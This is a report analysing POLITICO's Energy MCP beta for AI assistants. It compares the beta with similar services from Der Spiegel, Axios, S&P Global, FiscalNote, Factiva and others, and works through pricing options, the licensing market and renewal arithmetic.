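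A new complaint could go to a different arbitrator. Earlier awards don't bind arbitrators the way a higher court's decisions bind a lower court, but they usually carry considerable weight when the same employer and union dispute the same clause. The decision probably wouldn't help POLITICO's journalists in Brussels and London, who work outside the American union's contract, even if the server searches their articles too.

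The current contract may also expire before anyone settles the question. It is a three-year agreement from 2024, so it should end in 2027, the same year as the beta. In the next negotiations, the union could ask for a clause on outside assistants, and POLITICO could ask for an exemption for services that only supply published articles.

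## What have other publishers and information companies done?

Several publishers and data companies already offer services like the Energy MCP, but very few have said how people use them. The German news magazine Der Spiegel has said the most about usage. It opened the Nazi party's membership files to users of ChatGPT and Claude less than four weeks before POLITICO announced its test. Axios is selling its reporting as feeds for its customers' AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Energy professionals can also connect market data, bill tracking and official documents to an AI assistant, so POLITICO has to offer them something those sources don't.

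### Der Spiegel's Nazi party files

Der Spiegel launched its first MCP server on 21 October 2026. A user with a free Der Spiegel account can ask Claude or ChatGPT whether a great-grandfather joined the Nazi party. If the server finds his index card, the assistant shows a scan of it and uses the magazine's articles to put it in context. Langer, who interviewed the project team and tested the service, reports that it draws on dozens of these articles.

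Nazi officials ordered the cards destroyed in the last days of the Second World War, but a paper mill operator named Hanns Huber gave them to American forces instead of pulping them, according to *One Name at a Time*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. For decades, anyone who wanted to check on a relative had to apply to Germany's Federal Archives or search microfilm in the United States.

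In March 2026 the US National Archives put scans of about 12 million cards online. The weekly Die Zeit opened a search engine for them in early April, and Der Spiegel followed a month later, as Arens reported in *Schluss mit Familienlegenden* (2026) for the Catholic news agency KNA. The daily Süddeutsche Zeitung and the tabloid Bild have built search engines too.

Ole Reissmann, Der Spiegel's head of AI, told Langer that the card index works well at all of these publishers. He said MCP also lets the chatbot read Der Spiegel's articles as well as the card. If a card shows that a man joined on 1 May 1933, the date alone means little to most people. An article about the rush to join after Hitler came to power could help the chatbot explain how common that was.

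Only paying readers can use the search engine on Der Spiegel's website. They had been using it for about half a year when the chatbot version opened, as Thaidigsmann noted in *Beim »Spiegel« kann man jetzt mit der Nazi-Kartei chatten* (2026), an admiring column in the weekly Jüdische Allgemeine. Chatbot users can search the same records for free. Der Spiegel may hope that some of them will subscribe later, since it can contact everyone who registers.

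#### Limits on the assistant

Der Spiegel's server has what Langer calls "its own guardrails". Steering the language model is difficult because the magazine can't prompt it. Like POLITICO, the magazine can describe its tools, add notes to its results and refuse a search, but the model still writes the answer.

An assistant needs such guidance because the records may be incomplete. They cover 6.6 million people, according to DW's *Were Grandma and Grandpa Nazis?* (2026), whereas Arens estimates that the party had about 10.2 million members between 1925 and 1945. If both figures are right, roughly a third of the members are missing from the files. An assistant that finds no card should say that it found none, rather than "Your grandfather was not in the party", which would mislead many families.

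A match can also be wrong, because many Germans shared names like Karl Müller. The user can check a match by comparing the details on the scanned card with what the family knows.

Der Spiegel has an easier job than POLITICO in one respect. Its cards describe events that ended in 1945, and an editor could read a few dozen supporting articles in a week or two. POLITICO's energy reporters publish new articles every day, some of which make older ones out of date.

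#### Early results

Gerret von Nordheim, who leads the project and is deputy head of the magazine's research and fact-checking department, said that "interest has exceeded our expectations". The team had feared that many people would find the service too difficult to set up, but Langer reports that they did not.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. It comes from the person in charge, a week after the launch, and doesn't include the number of users. The team's expectations may also have been low, because it feared that few people would manage the set-up. Der Spiegel has also said that hundreds of thousands of readers have made millions of searches, but Arens gives those figures for the search engine that opened in the spring and doesn't count chatbot users separately.

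Set-up is also different for POLITICO. Someone curious about a grandfather can connect Der Spiegel to a personal account in a few minutes, but a POLITICO tester at a utility may have to wait for the IT department to approve the connector. Most people will look up their relatives only once, while POLITICO's testers already pay for its reporting and use it at work, so they have a reason to keep using the service after the first week.

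### Does the data have to be missing from the open web?

Reissmann told Langer that services like Der Spiegel's need "really good data" that people can't find on the open web. Langer thinks the Nazi party files meet that standard, unlike ordinary news.

Taken literally, this condition rules out the files too. DW points out that anyone can click through the cards on the US National Archives' website without registering. Der Spiegel added a convenient way to search them and its own articles about the period. FERC.ai similarly searches a regulator's public filings, which people can already read for free. A looser version of Reissmann's rule fits both cases better, in which the service has to give the model something that an ordinary web search can't.

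POLITICO's energy reporting partly meets that condition. Pro's analysis, the E&E News archive and most of POLITICO's energy newsletters are for subscribers. But free energy and environment coverage continues on POLITICO's main website, according to E&E News, and an assistant with web search could find it without the Energy MCP.

POLITICO has divided its energy coverage this way for years. When it moved the newsletter Morning Energy behind the paywall, it gave other readers a free one called Power Switch. In its notice about the change, *Morning Energy is Changing*, POLITICO Pro promised that subscribers would keep getting "actionable scoops" and policy-focused analysis.

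A paywall keeps an article off the open web, but other outlets can still report the news in it. If POLITICO reveals at 7 a.m. that the White House will drop a pipeline rule, other outlets may have confirmed the story by lunchtime. A lobbyist who asks Claude about the rule at 8 a.m. would need POLITICO's reporting, but by the afternoon a web search would give much the same answer.

Smaller stories appear in fewer places. If a POLITICO reporter is the only journalist at a utility commission hearing in Missouri, nobody else may write about it. The Energy MCP should therefore help most with questions about state regulators, minor dockets and old committee fights, and least with the biggest national stories. If testers mostly ask about those, the service could look less useful than it is.

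Reissmann said that Der Spiegel is now looking for other large databases that aren't publicly available. POLITICO already has directories of officials and bill trackers that are structured, regularly updated and sold only to subscribers, so they would probably meet Reissmann's condition better than news articles do. But in the announcement carried by Editor & Publisher, POLITICO describes the Energy MCP as access to its reporting, so the beta may not include these databases.

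### Axios Direct

Axios, an American news company known for very short articles, has instead designed a new product called Axios Direct that delivers reporting as a feed, a continuous stream of new items in a standard format. Jacquelyn Cameron, Axios's chief revenue officer, presented it at a publishing conference in Florida on 16 September 2026. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) compares it to a mix of a Bloomberg terminal and RSS, an old format for following websites.

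Axios plans three feeds, each for a different type of customer:

| Customer | What the feed is for | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Investment companies with a lot of money under management | Their agents use reporting on mergers and acquisitions | Launched in autumn 2026 |
| Companies that train their own language models | The models learn from Axios's reporting | Planned for 2027 |
| Individual subscribers | Axios sends its reporting to their personal agents | Planned |

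Buyers of the first feed pay an annual fee based on their size and the value of the assets they manage. A fund with $50 billion would presumably pay much more than one with $500 million for the same articles, because it can make more money from an early report of a merger. Axios expects most buyers to be existing customers of Axios Pro Deals, its paid service on mergers and investments. Cameron called the feed "an important upsell for them".

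Axios charges human readers $2,499 a year for a Pro Deals subscription that covers every topic, according to *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarizes a report by WIRED. Axios doesn't appear to have published its rates for the feed.

Axios is also removing some of the narrative from what it puts in the feeds, so that software gets more structured information. An investment agent needs the names of the companies, the price and the date, but not the story of how two chief executives fell out, which might interest a human reader. Allison Murphy, the chief operating officer, resists the idea that Axios now writes for machines, and described AI as "a tool that helps us reach our audience".

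A feed and a search server suit different work. Axios Direct sends new items whether or not anyone has asked a question, and an investment company's software can react within seconds. The Energy MCP searches for relevant articles only after a subscriber asks a question. An energy trader who wants to know immediately when a regulator blocks an export terminal would be better off with a feed, while a lawyer researching the history of export permits needs a search.

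A feed can also be more private for the customer. If a fund stores the Axios items on its own computers and searches them there, Axios doesn't see what the fund is looking for. POLITICO's server, by contrast, receives a query every time the assistant uses it. But with a feed, each customer ends up with a copy of the articles, which is harder for the publisher to withdraw when the contract ends or a story turns out to be wrong.

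Every, a small American publisher that covers technology, lets its subscribers choose the format. Some of its guides have buttons that open them in Claude or ChatGPT, and a recent 8,000-word article came with a database of the underlying reporting. A subscriber can have an agent turn that material into a summary, a podcast or a video. A subscription costs $288 a year, and Every's founder, Dan Shipper, thinks of that price as covering both the reader and the reader's agents.

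WIRED gave no revenue figures for either company's experiments. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a communication professor at the University of Copenhagen, called the market for such products "emerging" and "extremely uneven" and said publishers still don't know how to price access for agents.

### Energy data and policy tracking

POLITICO's energy customers can already connect several other specialist sources to AI tools, and S&P Global Energy is one of the largest. The company says its MCP servers work in Microsoft Copilot and two business platforms, Databricks and AWS Quick, and that customers can access only what their subscriptions cover. It also plans AI agents that specialise in particular commodities.

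The version for Microsoft 365 Copilot has separate tools for different markets, which S&P Global lists as liquefied natural gas, crude oil, chemicals, refined fuels, and gas and power in the Americas. A user can ask how much gas is in storage in the United States or how profitable the world's refineries are, and get an answer from S&P's datasets.

S&P also has a standard contract addendum that explicitly permits customers to use its data with generative AI and agents, according to S&P Global Energy, so customers' lawyers don't have to work out whether an older contract allows it. If Energy MCP goes on sale, its subscribers will also need to know whether their contracts allow such use, particularly if they want to put the service's answers into documents for clients.

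The claim on the same page that source links in S&P's own chatbot "eliminate hallucinations" is too strong. Links let readers check an answer, but the assistants in the broadcasters' study often attached links that didn't support their answers.

Besides supplying datasets, S&P competes with POLITICO in news and political analysis. One of its sample prompts is for a political and regulatory analysis of the shipping industry, and another mentions its news features. Most of the samples begin with "Using AI Ready Data", S&P's name for this material. POLITICO may have to teach its customers similar phrases, as Modo Energy does, because subscribers may have several energy sources connected at once.

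FiscalNote, a Washington company that tracks legislation and regulation, competes with another part of POLITICO Pro. In March 2026 it added MCP to its PolicyNote data service, which covers Congress, all 50 states and more than 100 countries. Developers can sign up without first going through a salesperson, according to BriefGlance's *FiscalNote Aims to Become the AI Backbone for Policy Intelligence* (2026). The article gets the full name of MCP wrong, so its technical details may also be unreliable. Lumen Technologies, a telecoms company, and ICE Data Services, which sells financial data, were already using PolicyNote data in their own systems.

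An assistant connected to FiscalNote could check every morning for state bills on data centres and report any changes. POLITICO Pro's trackers do similar work, but the Energy MCP may not include them. If it doesn't, a subscriber who wants both a bill's status and reporting on it would need two services.

### Official documents

Permeta, a company based in Portland, Oregon, makes FERC.ai. According to Permeta, the service covers the project applications, technical filings and decisions in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's online e-Library and cites them directly. A lawyer could ask which companies have objected to a pipeline, then open each objection to check the answer.

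The Government Publishing Office's server for GovInfo is free and covers official publications from across the federal government. It is still a public preview with basic search and retrieval. The office released it partly to get feedback from developers and keeps the instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A lawyer without technical help might find Der Spiegel's version of MCP much easier to set up.

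No accuracy figures for the GovInfo server appear to be available. The U.S. Digital Corps pilot tested different servers, for health and spending data.

### News archives and financial news

Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, offers its Factiva news archive through a connector for ChatGPT. Users need a Factiva subscription and a ChatGPT account that belongs to their organisation. Answers include citations and links to the original articles. Drio's *Dow Jones Factiva*, a copy of the ChatGPT listing, also states that customers may not use the articles to train AI or share them outside the organisation.

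A rule against outside sharing would be awkward for many POLITICO Pro customers. Unlike banks, which can keep their research internal, lobbying firms sell briefings to clients. POLITICO advertised its earlier Report-Builder as a way to make documents for clients, so it may find it hard to forbid customers from making them in Claude.

Factiva can offer far more outlets than POLITICO because it licenses articles from other publishers. *Dow Jones' Factiva surpasses 8,000 licensed sources for GenAI applications* reports that Factiva had permission to use more than 8,000 news and business sources with generative AI. An energy company that wants broad coverage could choose Factiva and treat POLITICO as an extra.

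Financial information companies also make their news and data available in AI applications. MT Newswires supplies real-time financial news inside Claude and ChatGPT through MCP. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) lets customers use the data they already license in any AI application that supports MCP, according to LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI*.

Having a connector no longer sets a product apart, because so many companies use the same standard. A-Team Insight's *Now the MCP Layer is Commoditised, Are Entitlements the Next Challenge?* makes this argument about financial data. The harder problem, named in its title, is controlling who may see what. POLITICO has the same problem on a smaller scale with its federal, state and European packages.

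Smaller publishers may not want to run their own server. In October 2026 Silverchair, which runs websites for scholarly publishers, started a pilot in which several of them share one MCP service. Each keeps its own brand and access rules, as Hansen reported in *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding access to research from independent publishers* (2026). Specialist news publishers could do the same, so that a reader who subscribes to three energy newsletters would have to connect only once.

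That would be close to the future Nicholas Diakopoulos described to Digiday, in which people can use several news subscriptions in one chatbot. POLITICO's beta gives testers only one publisher's coverage of one subject, energy.

### How the services compare

The table covers the main services an energy professional or a publisher might compare with POLITICO's. A dash means the company doesn't appear to have published the detail.

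| Service | Content | Intended customers | Access | Price | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO Energy MCP | Energy reporting | Business decision-makers | Selected Pro Energy subscribers, in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot | — | — |
| Der Spiegel | Nazi party cards and related articles | The general public | Free account, in ChatGPT and Claude | Free | Interest above expectations, but no number of users |
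| Axios Direct (first feed) | Reporting on mergers and acquisitions | Investment companies | Feed for the customer's agents | Annual fee based on company size and assets | — |
| S&P Global Energy | Forecasts, market data, research and commentary | Energy and commodity companies | Subscription, in Copilot and other business software | — | — |
| FiscalNote | Legislation and regulation | Companies and their government affairs teams | Access keys for developers | — | Names two companies that use its data |
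| FERC.ai | Federal energy filings and decisions | People who follow the regulator's cases | Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT | — | — |
| GovInfo | Official federal publications | Researchers, analysts and the public | Public preview | Free | — |
| Factiva | Articles from thousands of outlets | Companies and other organisations | The organisation's ChatGPT account | Requires a Factiva subscription | — |

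None of the companies in the table has published how often its service answers questions correctly, so a buyer who wants to compare POLITICO with Factiva or S&P has to run the same questions through each.

### What POLITICO's reporting adds

Suppose a power company wants to know whether federal regulators will approve a new gas pipeline. FERC.ai can find the application and the objections to it. S&P Global Energy has data on gas prices and pipeline flows, which help show whether anyone needs the pipeline. FiscalNote can find a state bill that might block it, and GovInfo has the text of the federal law the regulators must apply.

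None of these is likely to reveal that a senator has privately asked the commission's chair to delay the vote, or that one commissioner has doubts. Officials and lobbyists tell reporters such things, often days before any document appears. If the company learns of the doubts on Monday, it can still offer a concession before Thursday's vote. POLITICO's journalists are most valuable to subscribers in that short period.

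After the vote, the commission's order is the better source for what it decided, and an article predicting the decision loses most of its value. But an article can still explain the decision. The order may give only legal reasons, while a reporter may have learned that a commissioner changed sides after a call from a governor. A company preparing its next application would want to know that.

Reporters also tell subscribers which few filings matter each week, since the commission receives far more than any lawyer can read. This advantage may shrink, because an assistant connected to FERC.ai could read hundreds of filings and pick out the unusual ones, though it couldn't phone a commissioner's former aide to ask why one was withdrawn.

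Reporting is also harder to check than a filing or a price. A client can open a docket and confirm that a company objected to a pipeline, but can't question POLITICO's anonymous sources. Market data is uncertain too, especially forecasts, but S&P can publish its methods. A careful subscriber would therefore use POLITICO to learn what is about to happen and who is behind it, but wait for the official document before telling a client that it has happened.

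## How could the service make money, and what could it cost POLITICO?

POLITICO's simplest option is to include the Energy MCP in the Pro Energy subscription and hope that more customers renew. It could also sell the service as an add-on, charge by use, or ask the AI companies to pay. POLITICO doesn't appear to have announced any of these plans. The main financial risk is that customers keep the subscription but buy fewer seats.

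### Four ways to charge

| Model | Who pays | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the subscription | The subscriber, at no extra charge | Customers can start without a new contract | Heavy use brings in no extra money |
| Sold as an extra | The subscriber, on top of the current price | New income from customers who value it | Many may not buy it |
| Charged by use | The subscriber, for each search or article | Income grows with use | Customers can't predict their bills |
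| Paid for by the AI company | Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft | Subscribers pay nothing more | The AI company has more power over the price |

Most data companies with a working MCP server include it in the existing subscription, according to *What MCPs mean for Data & Analytics Providers*, an analysis by Asymmetrix, a research firm that follows the industry. A customer who pays for the financial data service FactSet, for example, can also use its data through MCP. But the provider earns nothing extra if an AI agent runs ten times as many searches as an analyst used to.

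Some companies combine the first two models by including basic access and charging for higher limits or more data. For instance, POLITICO could include this year's articles and charge for the E&E News archive or its bill trackers.

Asymmetrix also describes charging for finished work, such as a research brief. That would be difficult for POLITICO because the assistant writes the brief and POLITICO never receives it. Charging for each search is technically easier, since every search comes with a subscriber's token. A law firm might pass the charge on to a client, but a utility with a fixed budget might tell its staff to search less.

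The Economist sells corporate clients access to its articles through an API, for use in their own closed systems. Its president, Luke Bradley-Jones, told Digiday that this business was "already growing at a really good lick" but wouldn't disclose the revenue or name any clients.

Under all four models, POLITICO avoids the large cost of computing AI answers, because customers who use MCP pay for it through their Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot accounts. A publisher that runs its own AI assistant has to cover that cost itself. POLITICO still has to pay for the server, the search engine, customer support and any editors who label articles.

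### The market for news content in late 2026

Payment from the AI companies looks unlikely at the moment. The big licensing deals seem to be slowing down, as Pachal (2026) reported in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, in the trade publication The Media Copilot. One publishing executive told a Digiday event in London that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who keeps a database of AI projects in newsrooms, told the Reuters Institute that the market for deals with model makers was effectively closed. These are two people's impressions, and nobody seems to have counted the deals. Some publishers can still get one, since Future renewed its deal with OpenAI in December.

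Copyright is one reason for the slowdown. Pachal (2026) argued in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that AI companies have little incentive to pay for training material while a court might still declare it free to use. In The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Justice Department took the AI companies' side on training but conceded that an output that reconstructs and spreads a copyrighted work "may not be transformative", which would weaken a fair-use defence. Publishers may therefore have a better claim to payment for answers than for training.

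The newer payment schemes pay publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began letting publishers charge AI companies each time a bot copied a page. In July 2026 it switched to paying for answers, with You.com and Ceramic.ai as its first partners. Pachal reports that Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

A publisher would get paid for far fewer pages this way. The marketing software company AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages that ChatGPT retrieved and found that only about 15% appeared in its final answers. The rest can still be useful. A study of 1.4 million prompts by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit for context on topics but rarely credited it. Both studies looked at ChatGPT's use of the web, and an assistant might use a larger share of what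 it retrieves from a specialist archive.

Publishers also have little power over prices because brokers already sell copies of web pages cheaply. Exa, one of the largest, charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. Estimates of the brokers' total sales are rough. Pachal's figure of about $1 billion comes from a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein, who was citing someone else's estimate.

At Exa's price, POLITICO would earn almost nothing from its reporting. Suppose a client has ten people who each run 30 searches a day, 250 days a year, and each search returns five articles. The client would pay $375 a year for 375,000 articles. If it paid only for the 15% that ended up in answers, it would pay about $56. To collect $15,000 a year from this client, POLITICO would have to charge four cents per article returned, or 40 times Exa's price.

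POLITICO has a reason to charge more because most of its energy newsletters and analysis aren't on the open web. Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting, thinks AI companies pay so little because most content isn't unique. An AI company needs only one good enchilada recipe, but it has no substitute for the only report of a private meeting at a regulator.

That advantage depends on preventing others from copying the paid articles. Fiona Spooner of the Financial Times said one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, from 700,000 internet addresses. POLITICO also offers trials, so it would need strict search limits for trial users if it let them connect an assistant.

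### The case that it makes a subscription more useful

A lobbyist who already drafts briefings in Claude could use POLITICO's reporting several times a day, alongside the client's own documents, without opening its website. Someone who uses a service that often is less likely to cancel it.

Better answers could also help the service make money. Asymmetrix cites a benchmark by Daloopa that is consistent with the US Digital Corps pilot. AI agents answered close to 90% of questions correctly with structured databases connected through MCP, while the same models got between 20% and 71% right with web search alone. Daloopa sells financial data about companies, so it has an obvious interest in that result. Asymmetrix also advises data providers to connect structured data first, because research written as prose loses more when a model condenses it.

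Heavier use could also help POLITICO negotiate prices. Morningstar (2026) told investors that it prices PitchBook, its database of private companies, contract by contract, partly according to how deeply and broadly a client uses it. POLITICO could likewise use a utility's daily searches of its reporting to justify a price, but only if its sales staff knew about those searches. According to an article on a reading list from Silverchair, academic publishers' standard usage reports can't count reading that has moved to AI platforms. If POLITICO's sales staff looked only at website visits, they could mistake a client who had switched to Copilot for one about to cancel.

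However, connectors are already common. Asymmetrix counts more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and large companies usually need extra software to manage more than a few dozen connections. Offering a connector may not persuade anybody to renew, but some customers might leave without one. The Energy MCP could therefore be worth its cost even if renewals only stayed level.

No publisher appears to have released renewal rates for customers who use an MCP connection, so the link between convenience and renewals is still a guess.

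### The case that it weakens the publisher

#### Fewer visits

Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft have acknowledged that chatbots replace visits to websites. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period", in a document unsealed in the Times case in September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that using chatbots "has substituted" for visiting the original sources, according to Pachal.

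POLITICO Pro loses less money from lost visits than a site that depends on advertising does, because its subscribers pay whether they visit or not. High-priced subscriptions already brought in more than half of POLITICO's revenue during Donald Trump's first term, according to Digiday's *Politico's Poppy MacDonald*.

But someone who opens Morning Energy to read about one bill may notice a Texas case they wouldn't have thought to ask about. An assistant mostly answers the questions it's asked. The newsletters will still arrive by email, and POLITICO can check whether testers open them less often than before the beta.

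#### Less visible bylines

Some subscribers value particular reporters. A lawyer will look for the name of a journalist who has already broken three stories about a commission. An AI assistant may credit the reporter's work only to POLITICO, or to no one. This could eventually affect the reporting too, since officials are more likely to return a call from a reporter whose stories their colleagues read.

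POLITICO's server can send the author's name and a link with every passage, but the AI assistant can still leave the name out. Asymmetrix considers source links the minimum for any data provider, because without them the provider's work appears uncredited in somebody else's answer.

#### Fewer paid seats

If one person on a utility's ten-seat subscription can have Claude write a morning briefing for the other nine, the utility may question paying for their seats.

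Colleagues could always forward a newsletter to each other, but an assistant makes sharing a bigger problem because it can write a different briefing for each colleague in seconds. POLITICO can require everyone who uses the connector to have a seat, but it can't easily stop people from sharing the answers. Teams would still have some reason to keep their seats if the connector didn't replace Pro's alerts, directories and online briefings.

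POLITICO could also stop charging by seat and set one price for a whole company, as Axios does for its first Axios Direct feed. Small teams at large companies might object.

#### Dependence on the AI companies

An AI company can change what its customers pay or get without asking the publishers connected to it. On 20 July 2026, Anthropic stopped including Claude Fable 5, then its top model, in subscriptions and began charging for it by use, according to the newsletter News Machines. Anthropic said the change would last only until it had more computing capacity. A subscriber who relied on that model to read POLITICO's articles would have had to pay extra to keep using it, and POLITICO could not have prevented the change.

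AI companies could also make their models favour other sources, or produce their own energy briefings. If a bank manages its connectors through a single gateway run by another company, its staff might think of the gateway as their source of energy news and forget which publishers supply the news.

POLITICO's best protection is that its customers still sign contracts with POLITICO and pay it directly. If one AI company's terms became unacceptable, POLITICO could withdraw from that assistant and stay in the other two. It is also building up its own channels. Its planned global app will tailor its selection to the reader's location, and Tobitt reported in September that POLITICO had recently expanded to Australia and was preparing to launch in Spain.

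POLITICO could stay out of the assistants altogether, but that would be risky. Bloomberg had no MCP server when Asymmetrix published its analysis, but it can wait because its customers do much of their work inside its terminals. Waiting is riskier for POLITICO because few lobbyists spend their whole day on its website.

### What a small change in renewals is worth

Suppose POLITICO has 1,000 energy accounts that pay $15,000 a year each. Without the Energy MCP, 850 of them renew. With it, 870 do.

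| | Without the service | With the service | With the service and smaller contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that renew | 850 | 870 | 870 |
| Average contract | $15,000 | $15,000 | $14,655 |
| Revenue from renewals | $12.75 million | $13.05 million | $12.75 million |

The 20 extra accounts bring in $300,000. The gain disappears if the average renewed contract shrinks by $345, or about 2.3%:

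1 − 850 ÷ 870 = 0.023

The price cancels out of this calculation, so the 2.3% applies to contracts of any size. The dollar gain depends on the price, and $15,000 is a cautious assumption. The median POLITICO customer pays $12,690 a year, according to *Politico*, a page from Vendr, which helps businesses buy software. SpendHound's *Actual POLITICO Pro Pricing 2026* (2026), which draws on 160 customers' contracts, gives much higher averages of $35,685 for companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and $84,948 for larger ones. A few very large contracts can pull an average far above the median, and the two firms have different clients. Neither firm separates the price of the energy package from the rest of Pro.

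The assumed renewal rate may be too low. Fortune (2015) reported a rate of around 93% for POLITICO Pro, and Digiday's *Politico now has 20,000 paid subscribers*, also old, reported 90%. If renewals rose from 90% to 92%, the 20 extra accounts would still bring in $300,000, and a 2.2% fall in the average contract price would cancel that gain.

Lost seats could easily cause a fall of that size. If each account has ten seats at $1,500, the gain is gone once 200 of the 870 accounts drop one seat each. If the service also cost $200,000 a year to run, only $100,000 of the gain would remain, and a 0.8% fall in the average contract would erase it.

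POLITICO could make the same $300,000 by selling the service as an extra to 200 accounts at $1,500 each. That income would be easier to measure, but customers who didn't buy the extra would have no new reason to renew.

POLITICO could also use the service to justify a price rise. Publishers in Digiday's index of 14 companies raised subscription prices by 5% in 2025. If it didn't drive customers away, the same increase across 850 renewing accounts would bring in about $640,000, more than twice as much as the extra renewals. The index includes much cheaper products, such as Bloomberg's $399 subscription, so corporate customers may react differently.

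### How to tell whether the service is valuable

The number of queries is easy to count but is, on its own, a poor measure of how much people use the service. A model may run four searches to answer one question, and more if the search results are poor, so the count might fall if POLITICO improved them. An agent that checks for news every morning can produce hundreds of queries a year even if nobody reads its reports.

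Repeat use is a better measure than total use. If 50 people try the connector in the first week and 35 still use it in the eighth, they probably find it useful. If only five still use it, one agent running many searches could keep total use high. POLITICO should count the people who return each week and exclude scheduled searches where it can identify them.

Opened links show that someone wanted to read or check the original article. Few opened links are harder to interpret, because the summary may have been good enough or the assistant may have hidden the links. POLITICO could ask testers which explanation was right, and whether an answer had changed what they told a client.

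Seats per account would show whether teams are sharing one person's access. POLITICO should compare seat counts and newsletter opens before and after a team connects. It should also track the size of the renewed contract, because a team that goes from ten seats to eight counts as a successful renewal even though it now pays less.

Renewals matter most, but the beta can't show whether the service improves them. It lasts only a few months, so many testers' contracts won't come up for renewal before it ends. Reliably detecting a rise in the renewal rate from 85% to 87% would take about 4,700 accounts with the service and 4,700 without it. In 2015, all of POLITICO Pro had fewer than 2,000 accounts.

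Renewals also depend on things unrelated to the service. One customer told Vendr that clients who let a contract lapse lose their old discounts, which gives them a reason to renew even a product they seldom use. Politics can matter even more. In 2025, Fortune cited a senior POLITICO executive as saying that the federal government spent more than $16 million on the company's subscriptions. That is more than the 1,000 accounts in the example pay in total, so a government decision to cut subscriptions could hide any effect of the Energy MCP on renewals.
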